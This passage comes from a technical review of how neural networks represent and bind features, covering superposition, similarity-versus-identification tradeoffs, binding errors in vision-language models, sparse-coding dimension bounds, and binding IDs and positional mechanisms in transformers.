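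Nurisso and colleagues also simulated spaces with up to eight dimensions, in which similarity fell linearly with distance. As they added dimensions, the whole tradeoff curve shifted towards better identification, while the attainable generalisation stayed about the same. Language models represent things that vary in far more than eight ways, so the one-dimensional results may overstate the conflict in these models.

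### The toy model of superposition

The most direct evidence about feature superposition comes from an experiment on the standard toy model of it, the small network that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Nurisso and colleagues gave it 50 features and 10 hidden dimensions. Each input had exactly one active feature, which stood for one item. The network's output for feature j when feature i is active is

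ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the directions of the two features. This output served as the similarity between the two items. The researchers trained the network ten times on each objective and measured pS and pI throughout. They started from positive weights, so that all the directions overlapped heavily, because random directions are nearly orthogonal and would have favoured identification from the start.

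When the researchers trained the network only to reconstruct its input, identification improved steadily but similarity judgement did not improve at all. The network had pushed the 50 directions as far apart as 10 dimensions allowed. The remaining overlap looked random and acted as noise in the comparisons. If this noise has strength Δ and b is close to 0, the theory gives pI = 1/(1 + Δ), so noise of 0.1 limits identification to 0.91. Using the measured noise, the theory accurately predicted where identification stopped improving. Networks with more hidden dimensions had less interference and reached higher scores.

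Next, they trained the network to judge which of two points on a circle was closer to a third. Its scores for identification and similarity judgement both rose until they approached the theoretical limit. Identification then kept rising while similarity judgement declined, even though the training rewarded only similarity judgement. The directions of nearby points overlapped, while those of distant points had negative inner products, which the ReLU set to zero. The network had thus developed a finite resolution of its own, which shrank as training went on. The straight-line version of the theory fitted the results well.

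Both networks packed 50 features into 10 dimensions, so both were in superposition, but only the second could generalise by similarity. In the first, the overlap between two features was unrelated to how alike they were, so it harmed identification slightly and brought no benefit. How well a model generalises therefore depends on whether features with similar meanings overlap more, as well as on how tightly the model packs its features.

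The first result depends on the features being unrelated, which is rarely true of text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed clusters by category, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights. The months of the year formed a circle. Overlap can help such a network. "December" often appears in the same passages as "Christmas", so letting its direction add to the reading for "Christmas" usually makes that reading more accurate. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

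Tight packing can therefore produce meaningful overlap even if the network is trained only to reconstruct its input. But this overlap reflects which words occur together rather than which things are alike. December and Christmas occur together, though one is a month and the other a holiday. Red and blue are both colours but seldom describe the same object. Such overlap supports generalisation by similarity only where similar things also tend to occur together, as neighbouring months do.

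### Birds, birth years and coloured squares

Nurisso and colleagues then looked for the tradeoff in larger networks. They trained an image classifier on photographs of 200 bird species, both to identify the species and to place species with a recent common ancestor close together. As they gave more weight to evolutionary similarity, the classifier got better at judging which of two species was more closely related to a third, but worse at identifying species. At intermediate resolutions, generalisation improved by up to 25% and identification typically fell by 10% to 20%.

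This is weaker evidence than it seems. More weight on similarity meant less weight on identification, so some loss of identification would be expected even if the two did not conflict. In a narrow range of resolutions, a moderate weight on similarity also improved both scores. That is compatible with the theory, which sets an upper limit below which a network can improve at both tasks, but it means that the classifier was not always at the limit.

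The researchers tested three small language models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They told each model the birth years of two people and asked who was born closest to a third year. The models did worse as that year moved further from both birth years, which the researchers interpret as a resolution of about 70 to 80 years. But the models might instead compare distances by their ratio, which would make distant years harder even without a fixed resolution. For example, the birth years 1580 and 1620 are 70 and 30 years from 1650, but 320 and 280 years from 1900.

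A further test contradicted the theory's prediction for many items. The researchers gave the models up to 100 names with random birth years between 800 and 1599, and asked who was born in a particular year. A resolution of 75 years would make b about 0.18, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 6% with 100 names. But the models did well, and their performance declined only slowly as the list grew, probably because each year had its own token positions and attention could find an exact match. The pairings of names and years were new to the models, and Frankland and colleagues expect transformers to have human-like limits in that situation. The models did much worse when asked who was born closest to a given year, with a success rate that never exceeded 70%.

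Differences between the models gave the theory some support. Qwen was better than Gemma at the similarity task with short lists, and its identification declined faster as the lists grew. But all these tests measured the models' answers, so they don't show whether the directions for nearby years overlap.

Vision-language models, which process images together with text, fitted the theory better. Two of them had to match a coloured square to one of 4 to 12 squares in another image. Their accuracy followed the n-item formula, although the researchers fitted b separately to each model's results. The scores the models gave to wrong answers fell with distance in hue and then levelled off, as the theory assumes. Even so, Nurisso and colleagues write that showing the tradeoff itself in large models of this kind is "still outstanding".

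### Binding errors in vision-language models

If large models have overlapping codes, they should confuse objects that share features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested this on GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. In one task, the models had to say whether an image contained a particular object. They were always right when the target had a unique colour, such as a green circle among up to 50 red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects and much less often with more. The number of objects alone can't explain the drop in accuracy, since adding objects made no difference when the target's colour was unique.

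In a second task, models described every object in a crowded scene. The researchers counted the sets of three objects in which one pair shared a colour and another pair shared a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that loses track of the bindings might report a yellow X. Models made the most errors in scenes with the most such sets. Splitting an image into several smaller ones also helped. GPT-4v listed all the features correctly in 85% of problems shown as a single image and 100% of those shown as separate images, while Claude was perfect either way.

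The models could also count up to about five objects accurately but did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked alike. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem too, but identical objects have no differing attributes to mix up. The difficulty seems closer to identification, because the model has to keep similar items apart to count each one once.

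Campbell and colleagues argue that these failures suggest the models have factorised codes, because a model with a conjunctive code would not mix up features. Perhaps the models' varied training forced them to generalise. Campbell and colleagues could not examine the internal representations of the commercial models they tested, but *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examines those of a newer open model, Qwen2.5-VL. The pattern of similarities among its representations of single coloured shapes had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from a factorised code and 0.63 with the pattern expected from a conjunctive code. When the model searched for an object, it attended mostly to objects that shared a feature with the target.

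*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that vision-language models are still markedly worse than the brain at binding, especially when objects are crowded together or share features. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to write down the coordinates of each object before answering, which eliminated binding errors and helped the models generalise to scenes unlike those in their training. In a model that had already learned to write coordinates, attention moved from one object to the next, and replacing the attention pattern for one object with that for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates. This fits the prediction that working through items one at a time avoids the conflict, and it means that a model can both bind and generalise well if it takes more steps.

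Binding errors may also have a more specific cause than overlapping codes. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use an object's location as an index that links its features, whatever they are, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. On this account, overlapping codes make a binding mechanism necessary.

### Identification without binding

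The theorems of Nurisso and colleagues concern identification, which is a different task from binding. In the four-vector example from the first section, a network could identify either colour perfectly but could not tell which shape was red. Most of the errors that Campbell and colleagues studied are of this type. Models wrongly combine colours and shapes that are easy to tell apart, such as green and yellow or an X and a triangle, and the theorems can't explain such errors.

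Similarity does cause binding errors when a model has to find an item by one of its attributes, as in the simulations of Frankland and colleagues. If a text gives the ages of Anna and Anne, a model may return the wrong age because the name it looks up partly matches both stored names. This looks like a binding error even if the model stored each age with the right name. Comparing the names more precisely would help, but giving the two people more separate codes for age would not.

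Nurisso and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory covers only non-compositional representations, in which each item is a single point without parts. This restriction is serious because a code with parts can avoid much of the conflict. If items have eight independent attributes and b is 0.5 for each, the network can score 0.75 when judging similarity on any one attribute, which is the most the two-item formula allows. It can identify one of 100 items from a single attribute only 2% of the time, but comparing all eight raises this to 83%, because the probability that another item is within range on all eight is only 1 in 256. The same code can therefore both generalise on each attribute and identify whole items well, provided that the network has kept each item's attributes together.

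## The view that superposition competes with composition, and the reply from sparse coding

A code with separate parts can describe new combinations of them, but each part uses some of the network's capacity. In his 2023 note, Olah argues that combining features freely competes with representing more features than the network has neurons.

Olah distinguishes two ideas in the term "distributed representation". One is composition, in which independent features such as colour and shape combine freely. The other is superposition, which can apply to whole objects as well as to features. Researchers had usually placed codes on a single scale from local to distributed, though Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, had already objected that "local" and "distributed" describe neural coding poorly.

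### Thorpe's four codes

Olah borrows his examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, who in 1989 described four ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. There are four colours and four shapes, which make 16 possible objects. Each neuron is either on or off. One way to compare the four codes is by which objects a *linear readout* can select. A linear readout is a neuron in the next layer that adds up its inputs with fixed weights and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold.

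The *local* code has 16 neurons, one for each object, so it is a conjunctive code. A linear readout can select any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent several different objects at once, because each object activates its own neuron. A linear probe trained to detect red would succeed on this code even though, as Olah points out, the code has no feature for red. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a code is factorised.

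The *semi-local* code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes. It is a factorised code, which Olah calls compositional. A linear readout can select any colour, any shape or any one combination, but it can't select both black circles and white triangles while excluding all other combinations. The weights for black and circle would have to sum to more than the threshold, as would those for white and triangle, so the four weights together would exceed twice the threshold. But to exclude black triangles and white circles, the weights for each of those pairs must sum to no more than the threshold, so the same four weights can't exceed twice the threshold. With two objects, the code shows which colours and shapes are present but not which colour belongs to which shape.

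The *highly distributed* code has only four neurons, whose 16 on-off patterns stand for the 16 objects. A linear readout can pick out any single object but not most colours or shapes. The code can't show two objects at once. If a red square is 0011 and a blue circle is 0101, switching on both patterns gives 0111, the pattern for a third object.

The *semi-distributed* code keeps colour and shape separate but represents each with fewer neurons. In Olah's example, neurons A and B together mean green, while D and E together mean square. Three neurons can represent four colours if green is A and B, red is B and C, blue is A and C, and white is none of them. Doing the same for shapes brings the total to six neurons. For a single object, a linear readout can select everything it could in the semi-local code. With two objects, the code is worse than the semi-local one. Green with red activates A,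 B and C, and so does green with blue, so the activations don't determine which colours are present or which shapes they belong to.

The 16 objects form 65,536 possible sets. Counting the sets that a linear readout can select, when it sees one object at a time, gives:

| Code | Neurons | Selectable sets | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 65,536 | Yes, with bindings |
| Semi-local | 8 | 6,902 | Colours and shapes, without bindings |
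| Semi-distributed (six-neuron version) | 6 | 6,902 | Often ambiguous even about colours |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 1,882 | No |

The distinction between composition and superposition does not separate codes that bind from codes that don't. The local code has neither and binds perfectly, while the semi-local code has composition without superposition and does not bind. Olah mentions that the local code can represent arbitrary sets of objects, but his note is much more about composition than binding.

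### The volume argument

Olah counts activation patterns to argue that superposition competes with composition. A group of *b* on-off neurons has 2ᵇ patterns. If features combine freely, every combination needs its own pattern, so the neurons can hold only *b* features. If features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the neurons can hold 2ᵇ features. For twenty neurons, the limits are twenty features and about a million.

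The highly distributed code reverts to one pattern per coloured shape because it has no patterns left for colours and shapes that combine freely across several objects. It also loses the benefit of shared features, since the patterns for a red square and a red circle may have nothing in common. Olah concludes that generalising to new combinations and representing more features than there are neurons, two advantages often credited to distributed representations, trade off against each other.

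Sparsity reduces the conflict between superposition and composition. If most features are absent from most inputs, most combinations hardly ever occur, and the network can use their activation patterns for other features. Suppose there are a million features and exactly 100 are active at a time. There are about 2¹⁴⁷⁰ possible combinations, so distinguishing them takes about 1,470 bits rather than a million. The features still combine freely, in the sense that any 100 can occur together. Olah also makes this point, so sparse coding adds to his argument more than it refutes it, by showing how much room a network needs to mix the two strategies.

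The volume argument does not explain why the semi-local code loses bindings. The 16 objects form 120 pairs of different objects, which seven bits could distinguish. The semi-local code has eight neurons, but 72 of the pairs share a pattern with another pair. The code has enough volume for the bindings but loses them because it adds up the parts of each object.

### Reading sparse features

The reply draws on *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller number of measurements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes superposition as arguably just this idea applied to neural networks. Below, *m* is the number of features, *k* is the largest number active at once, and *d* is the number of dimensions.

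An activation provides *d* equations for *m* unknown feature strengths. When *m* is larger than *d*, infinitely many sets of strengths produce the same activation, but there may be only one that uses few features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) has the same vector as a salmon with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔). If at most two of the three colours can be active, only the dark red is possible. However, the code can then no longer represent salmon or white, which need all three.

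A sparse-coding algorithm searches for the few features that best reproduce each activation. For example, matching pursuit finds the direction that fits best, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains. Each correctly identified feature then stops interfering with the rest. This procedure makes matching pursuit a *nonlinear reader*, whereas a *linear reader* takes the inner product of the activation with one fixed vector for each feature.

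Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference between linear and nonlinear readout with two features in one dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the activation is the first feature minus the second. Applying a ReLU to the activation recovers the first feature, and applying one to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, the ReLU readout explains 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear readout explains half, however rare the features are.

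Elhage and colleagues wrote that features stored along directions are "linearly accessible". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that this is a stronger claim than linear storage. They compared the number of dimensions that each kind of reader needs:

nonlinear reader: order of k · log(m/k) is enough
linear reader: order of (k² / log k) · log(m/k) is necessary

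They also proved that on the order of k² · log m dimensions are enough for the linear reader. For a fixed *k*, the number of features either reader can handle therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The two readers differ in how many dimensions they need when many features are active at once.

The linear formula contains k² because every reading must be correct to within ε even in the worst case, when all *k* active features push it in the same direction. Each feature can then contribute at most ε/k. Random directions have overlaps this small in about k² · log m / ε² dimensions. Far fewer dimensions would not be enough, because some feature would then have 2k others that each change its reading by more than ε/k. At least *k* of these changes would have the same sign, so an input with those *k* features active would cause an error greater than ε. Adding a bias and a ReLU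 to the linear reader doesn't change how the required number of dimensions grows, because the ReLU can't undo these errors.

A linear reader can recover features whose directions are nearly parallel, as long as the vector that reads each feature does not overlap with the directions of the others. Garg and colleagues constructed a code in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel but a linear reader still recovers every feature. However, the code needs long reading vectors, which also magnify noise. This matches the two-value model of binding, where a reader could separate two highly correlated role codes as long as there was little noise.

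*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, of which 100 are active. According to the formulas, a nonlinear reader needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one needs 20,000. A typical transformer with 4,096 dimensions would have more than enough for a nonlinear reader but far too few for a linear one.

Both figures leave out constant factors, which can be large. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery began to work at about twice k · ln(m/k), or 1,840 dimensions in this example. The figure of 20,000 is not a proven minimum, because with these numbers the proof for features of varying strength only covers errors above 2.2, and no feature has a strength above 1. The random construction behind the upper bound would need over two million dimensions, more than one for each feature, to keep every error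 below ½. The formulas are a more reliable guide to how the required number of dimensions grows than to how many a particular model needs.

### Two copies of every feature

The same formulas give a rough estimate of how many dimensions binding requires. Suppose a text describes two entities, and the model has a separate copy of every feature for each one. Both *m* and *k* then double, to two million and 200. A nonlinear reader needs about 1,840 dimensions, twice as many as before, and a linear reader needs about 70,000, three and a half times as many. These figures are only illustrative and still ignore constants.

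| Roles available | Entities described | Nonlinear reader | Linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 920 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,840 | 70,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,160 | 82,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 9,200 | 1,300,000 |

Empty roles add little to what either reader needs. Going from two roles to ten adds eight million features but increases that requirement by less than a fifth, as long as the text still describes only two entities. Wattenberg and Viégas were right that separate copies crowd the residual stream, but most of the crowding comes from copies that are active at the same time.

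A full conjunctive code, with a feature for every pair of attributes, would need far more dimensions. One entity with 100 active attributes would activate 4,950 pair features, and even a nonlinear reader would then need about 91,000 dimensions. With superposition, a model can have room for separate copies for each role but still not enough to represent every combination.

The high cost for linear readers depends on requiring them to be right for every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks how many dimensions are enough for a typical combination when the feature directions are random. Without noise, the answer is

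d = (2k / ε²) · ln(2m / δ)

where δ is the accepted probability that any of the *m* readings has an error above ε. The cost now grows with *k* rather than its square. With errors below ½ and a δ of 1%, one entity needs about 15,300 dimensions and two entities need about 31,700, constants included. On typical inputs, then, a second copy only doubles the cost for a linear reader too. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for a single layer with a ReLU. It can identify which features are active when their number is of order d/log m for random combinations, but only of order √(d/log m) if it must succeed on every combination.

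Even these figures may be stricter than a language model requires, because they are based on getting every reading right at once. Suppose a linear reader in 4,096 dimensions counts a feature as present if its reading exceeds ½. If overlaps are random and 100 of a million features are active, the reader is wrong about any given feature less than 0.1% of the time, but it still produces about 700 false alarms, seven times the number of active features. With two copies of every feature and 200 active, the error rate rises to 1.2% and the false alarms to about 24,000. A layer that uses only the reading for whether the first entity is red would therefore usually get the right answer, but one that needs a complete description of both entities would not.

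Real overlaps may also be less favourable than random ones. If the two copies of each attribute have a subspace correlation well above zero, they interfere in the same way every time. An average over random directions does not include this consistent interference, although a reader can learn to correct for it.

### What the copies do not share

The copies in this calculation have unrelated directions, so their subspace correlation is close to zero and almost nothing the model learns about one entity transfers to the other. Compressed sensing guarantees that a reader can recover the copies, but it gives no reason for them to be alike. Shi and colleagues found no general result showing that superposition improves generalisation.

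Using the copies also takes more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues review a result about networks that compute new features by checking whether pairs of stored features are both active. If a network design has a fixed number of layers and a fixed precision for each weight, it needs at least on the order of √(p · log p) neurons to be able to produce any list of *p* such checks, depending on its weights. For a million checks, this is about 3,700 neurons, ignoring constants. If the network must learn the same checks separately for a second entity, the number of checks doubles and the network needs about 5,400 neurons. A network built for one particular list may need fewer.

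Sparse coding can still favour general features within a single entity. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare learning a sparse code to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day could save space with the word "sidewalktree", but they would have to add "nosidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient when the two also occur apart. In the same way, sparse coding can favour a separate feature for red when a model's inputs include red things of many shapes.

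### How far real models meet the assumptions

Compressed sensing works only if activations contain little noise. "Noise" here mainly means whatever in the activation the assumed features don't account for, because a transformer computes the same activation whenever it reads the same text, apart from small rounding differences. Vompa shows that the noise a linear reader can tolerate shrinks in proportion to 1/√log m as the number of features, m, grows. With a million features and normally distributed noise, the largest error is about five standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.1 would bring it close to ½, before counting any interference.

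Vompa also trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With 32 active directions, a standard version explained 99.9% of the variance in one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B and 70% in one layer of the image model CLIP. The Qwen figure is weaker evidence of low noise than it looks, because a few extreme activations probably account for much of the variance there and small features could be missing. Replacing the original activations with the reconstruction raised the language model's loss from 1.98 to 2.08, so the missing part mattered.

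The gap between 920 and 20,000 dimensions matters only if some part of the model can read features nonlinearly. A single layer is subject to the worst-case linear limit, but several layers could refine an estimate step by step, much as sparse-coding algorithms do. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out such algorithms and says it is unknown to what extent language models do so.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well researchers can read superposed features from outside a model. Using synthetic data, they trained several methods on some combinations of active features and tested them on others. When given the true feature directions, a sparse-coding algorithm was about 97% accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. When it also had to learn the directions, it reached 92% in problems with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more features,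 it learned the directions poorly and became less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders also failed on new combinations. A model's own layers may have an easier task, because training adjusts the stored directions together with the layers that read them.

Nonlinear reading has so far brought little improvement on real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues averaged 95.8% accuracy with sparse coding and 95.6% with linear probes across eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B. These tasks concerned broad properties, such as a person's occupation or the sentiment of a review, which seem to be linearly accessible. None of the tasks held out combinations of properties from training, so they could not test whether nonlinear reading helps with new combinations.

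It is also uncertain whether activations are sums of a few stable features. Peng and colleagues proved that if an exact sparse description exists, and inputs combine its features richly enough, any exact description with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. They derived predictions for sparse autoencoders of different sizes and tested these predictions on two large models that turn texts into vectors. In dictionaries of 4,096 features, about 70% of the features recurred in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features, usually produced no shared features and never more than 15%. These results support the idea that many features are stable, although a sizeable minority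 were not.

They do not establish how many features are active at once. In many sparse autoencoders, including those that Vompa used, the researcher chooses that number in advance. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the spread of a sparse autoencoder's activity to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to carry its features without interference. This measures how tightly the layer packs its features, but it depends on the autoencoder having found the right ones. The example therefore assumes both that 100 features are active and that the number doubles when a text describes a second entity. If a model keeps the two entities at separate token positions, the residual stream at either position may never need to hold both sets of features in full.

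## The view that transformers bind with labels and token positions

Each token in a transformer has its own residual stream, so the model can store information about Alice at the token "Alice" and information about Bob at the token "Bob", then retrieve whichever is needed to answer a question. On this view, the model can use the same direction to represent red for every red thing, so it generalises as a factorised code does but avoids the superposition catastrophe.

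The model still has to connect the tokens that belong together. If Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, each name is at one position and its country at another. Giving both members of a pair the same label would connect them. In the previous section's example, a nonlinear reader needed about 920 dimensions for one entity and 9,200 for ten in the same vector. Ten labels add ten features, and only one of them is active at each position, so about 930 dimensions are enough, again ignoring constants. The model therefore needs fewer dimensions, but it must keep the vectors of earlier tokens available for attention.

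### Binding IDs

The evidence that language models use such labels begins with Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They called the labels binding IDs and studied them mostly in LLaMA-30b, using short texts like the one about Alice and Bob. Their proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. The model assigns one ID to the first pair in the text and another to the second, whatever the pairs contain.
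2. At the token for an entity, it adds a vector for the ID to the representation of the entity.
3. At the token for the attribute, it adds a vector for the same ID to the representation of the attribute.
4. When a question names an entity, it retrieves the attribute that has the same ID.

For entity *e* and attribute *a* in pair *k*, the activations are therefore

at the entity: f(e) + b(k)
at the attribute: g(a) + b′(k)

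The vectors b(k) and b′(k) can differ, as long as the model treats them as the same ID.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this with *activation patching*, copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. They first replaced the activation of the first country with that of the first country in a different text, keeping all other activations fixed. When asked about Alice, the model answered with the capital of the new country, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. The mechanism predicts this because the first pair has the same ID in both texts. But the model might instead have paired each name with the nearest country.

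Feng and Steinhardt tested whether location determines the pairing by changing where the activations appeared to be in the text. This is possible because LLaMA models mark position by rotating vectors when they compute attention, rather than by writing it into the residual stream. When the two names swapped apparent positions, the answers should have switched if location determined the pairing, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries also had little effect, except that the model somewhat favoured whichever country came later, regardless of the name in the question.

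The next experiment tested whether an ID really is a vector that the model adds. Averaging the activations of many second countries, and subtracting the average for first countries, cancels out the countries themselves and leaves the difference between the two IDs. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their IDs. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 samples and measured how often the model still gave the original answers:

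| Change to the activations | Questions about the first name | Questions about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The same difference vector worked for all the countries, which is good evidence of a factorised code. If the model had a separate direction for each combination of country and ID, a difference vector averaged over many countries would not have switched the answers so reliably.

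The IDs also transferred between tasks. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the IDs with ones estimated from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with IDs from the same task, 87% with IDs from texts that listed all the names before all the countries, 80% with IDs from texts about favourite foods and 71% with IDs from texts about coloured shapes. It was only 47% with IDs from biographies, where the attribute is a whole sentence. Chance was 33%. Exchanging IDs worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models than in smaller ones.

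Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception, in a multiple-choice task where a model had to remember which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Copying only the activations at the end of each option from a text with the letters reversed also reversed the model's answers, although the words at those positions were identical in both texts. The activations there must have recorded the letter and the option together. They call this *direct binding*. It requires one vector to represent both members of a pair, so it lacks the protection that separate positions give.

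### Order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt had shown what the IDs do, but not what distinguishes one from the next. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for the difference in Llama2-7B. Each text paired seven objects with boxes, starting, for example, with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activation of the box's name in the question varied most. In the middle layers, the activations for the different boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text had mentioned the boxes.

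Moving one step along this direction made the model answer that Box Z contained the stone, and moving two steps made it answer that the box contained the map. Steps sometimes skipped an object or gave the same one twice, because each place in the order covers a range of values. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

The direction tracks order rather than token position. Putting filler words before the list moved every token to a later position but left the values along the direction almost unchanged. The direction also tracked order almost as well when the text merely mentioned the box and the object as being somewhere in the scene, so it doesn't depend on a relation between them. Models therefore seem to number things in the order they appear and use the numbers to pair them. This fits the earlier position experiment, since an activation that already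 contains its number keeps that number when researchers move it.

However, neighbouring IDs in a numbering can be hard to tell apart. Feng and Steinhardt had seen this in LLaMA-13b when they replaced the IDs of two pairs with new ones from a plane through the original IDs. Accuracy was about 50%, which is chance, when the new IDs were close together, but high when they were far apart, even for IDs outside the range that the model had produced itself.

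### Longer lists and other ways to find an entity

Numbering works well for two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 20 groups, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They studied nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found three mechanisms at work:

- The *positional* mechanism finds the place of the group in the list, such as second, and retrieves the answer from there. "Positional" here refers to the order of the groups, not to token positions.
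- The *lexical* mechanism uses the entity in the question. Asked what Ann loves, it looks for the item that goes with Ann.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

The third mechanism is necessary because a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Ann loves ale", the model computes the vector at "Ann" without access to "ale", so that vector cannot record what Ann loves. A lexical search for the person paired with ale would find no match at "Ann". The model must first retrieve a pointer to "Ann" and then follow it.

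To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts for which each mechanism predicted a different answer. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer. The model should then answer "jam" if the activation means "second group", "ale" if it means "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it is a pointer to "pie".

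When the list had 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined Gemma-2-2B's answers at the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of them in the middle. In the middle, the model often chose an item from a nearby group, as if the group's position were encoded only approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each favoured a single item, and they had more influence where the positional one was unreliable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) repeated the positional test on the same model and also found that the mechanism worked much better near the ends of the list than in the middle.

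Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula to predict the probability of each possible answer. It adds together a spike each for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms and a bell curve for the positional one, which is wider in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions scored 0.95 on average. A formula with only the positional mechanism, treated as a precise pointer, scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50). Replacing the bell curve with a spike in the full formula lowered its score to 0.85, so the positional mechanism's imprecision is part of the model's behaviour.

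Long texts weaken the combination. Padding the list with 10,000 tokens of filler reduced the lexical mechanism's influence, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied on positional binding, which tends to fail in contexts longer than those in training, while models that also learned from images matched content instead.

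These results complicate the labelling view. An item's number in a list is independent of content, so it can serve any pair, but it becomes imprecise as the list grows. Matching by content stays precise, but the vector at "ale" must then represent both ale and its link to Ann. The model must somehow distinguish "this is Ann" from "this goes with Ann", so the problem of representing two entities at one token returns.

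### Entities with several attributes

A single number per pair is not enough when a text gives several facts about each entity. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studied texts about people who were born in one city and now live in another. It found that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B number the relations as well as the entities. If Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, and Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, then Berlin has entity number 2 and relation number 2.

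The researchers fitted a linear map from the cities' activations in a middle layer to these two numbers. Two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted in two dimensions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. To test whether the models used the grid, the researchers moved a city's activation across it and asked questions such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The models favoured a city most when its activation was in the cell that matched the question, and less as the activation moved away. Disturbing the same activations in random directions had little effect.

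The grid is a factorised code, because the model can specify any of the 100 combinations of ten entities and ten relations with two numbers. Relations with similar meanings, such as working as something and serving as something, had similar positions, so the grid is not purely a numbering. This similarity might help a model treat related facts alike, but it should also make them easier to confuse, as in the similarity tasks of Nurisso and colleagues.

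It is less clear how far one grid generalises across topics. A map fitted to texts on one topic predicted the numbers with uneven accuracy on others. Predictions improved when the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two topics. But their formula uses a separate shift for each cell, so the correction already contains the numbers that the map is meant to recover, and some improvement was inevitable. In a document-level dataset of real text, they could identify the signal when the samples resembled those used for fitting.

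The grid can still be useful for monitoring. In texts about a nurse and a chief executive, the researchers used it to read from the token "female" which of the two was female. This worked 95% of the time when the text matched stereotypes and 94% when it contradicted them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) adds another low-dimensional index to this idea, for the context in which an attribute holds, such as what a character believes.

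### Changing a binding

Who has what can also change during a story. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave models texts in which three boxes contain a rabbit, a sock and a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes. A model could rewrite its record of what each box contains, or it could keep the original record and apply the swap only when a question arrives. In the second case, if Box R originally had ID 0 and Box S had ID 1, and their contents were swapped, a question about Box R would lead the model to look for ID 1.

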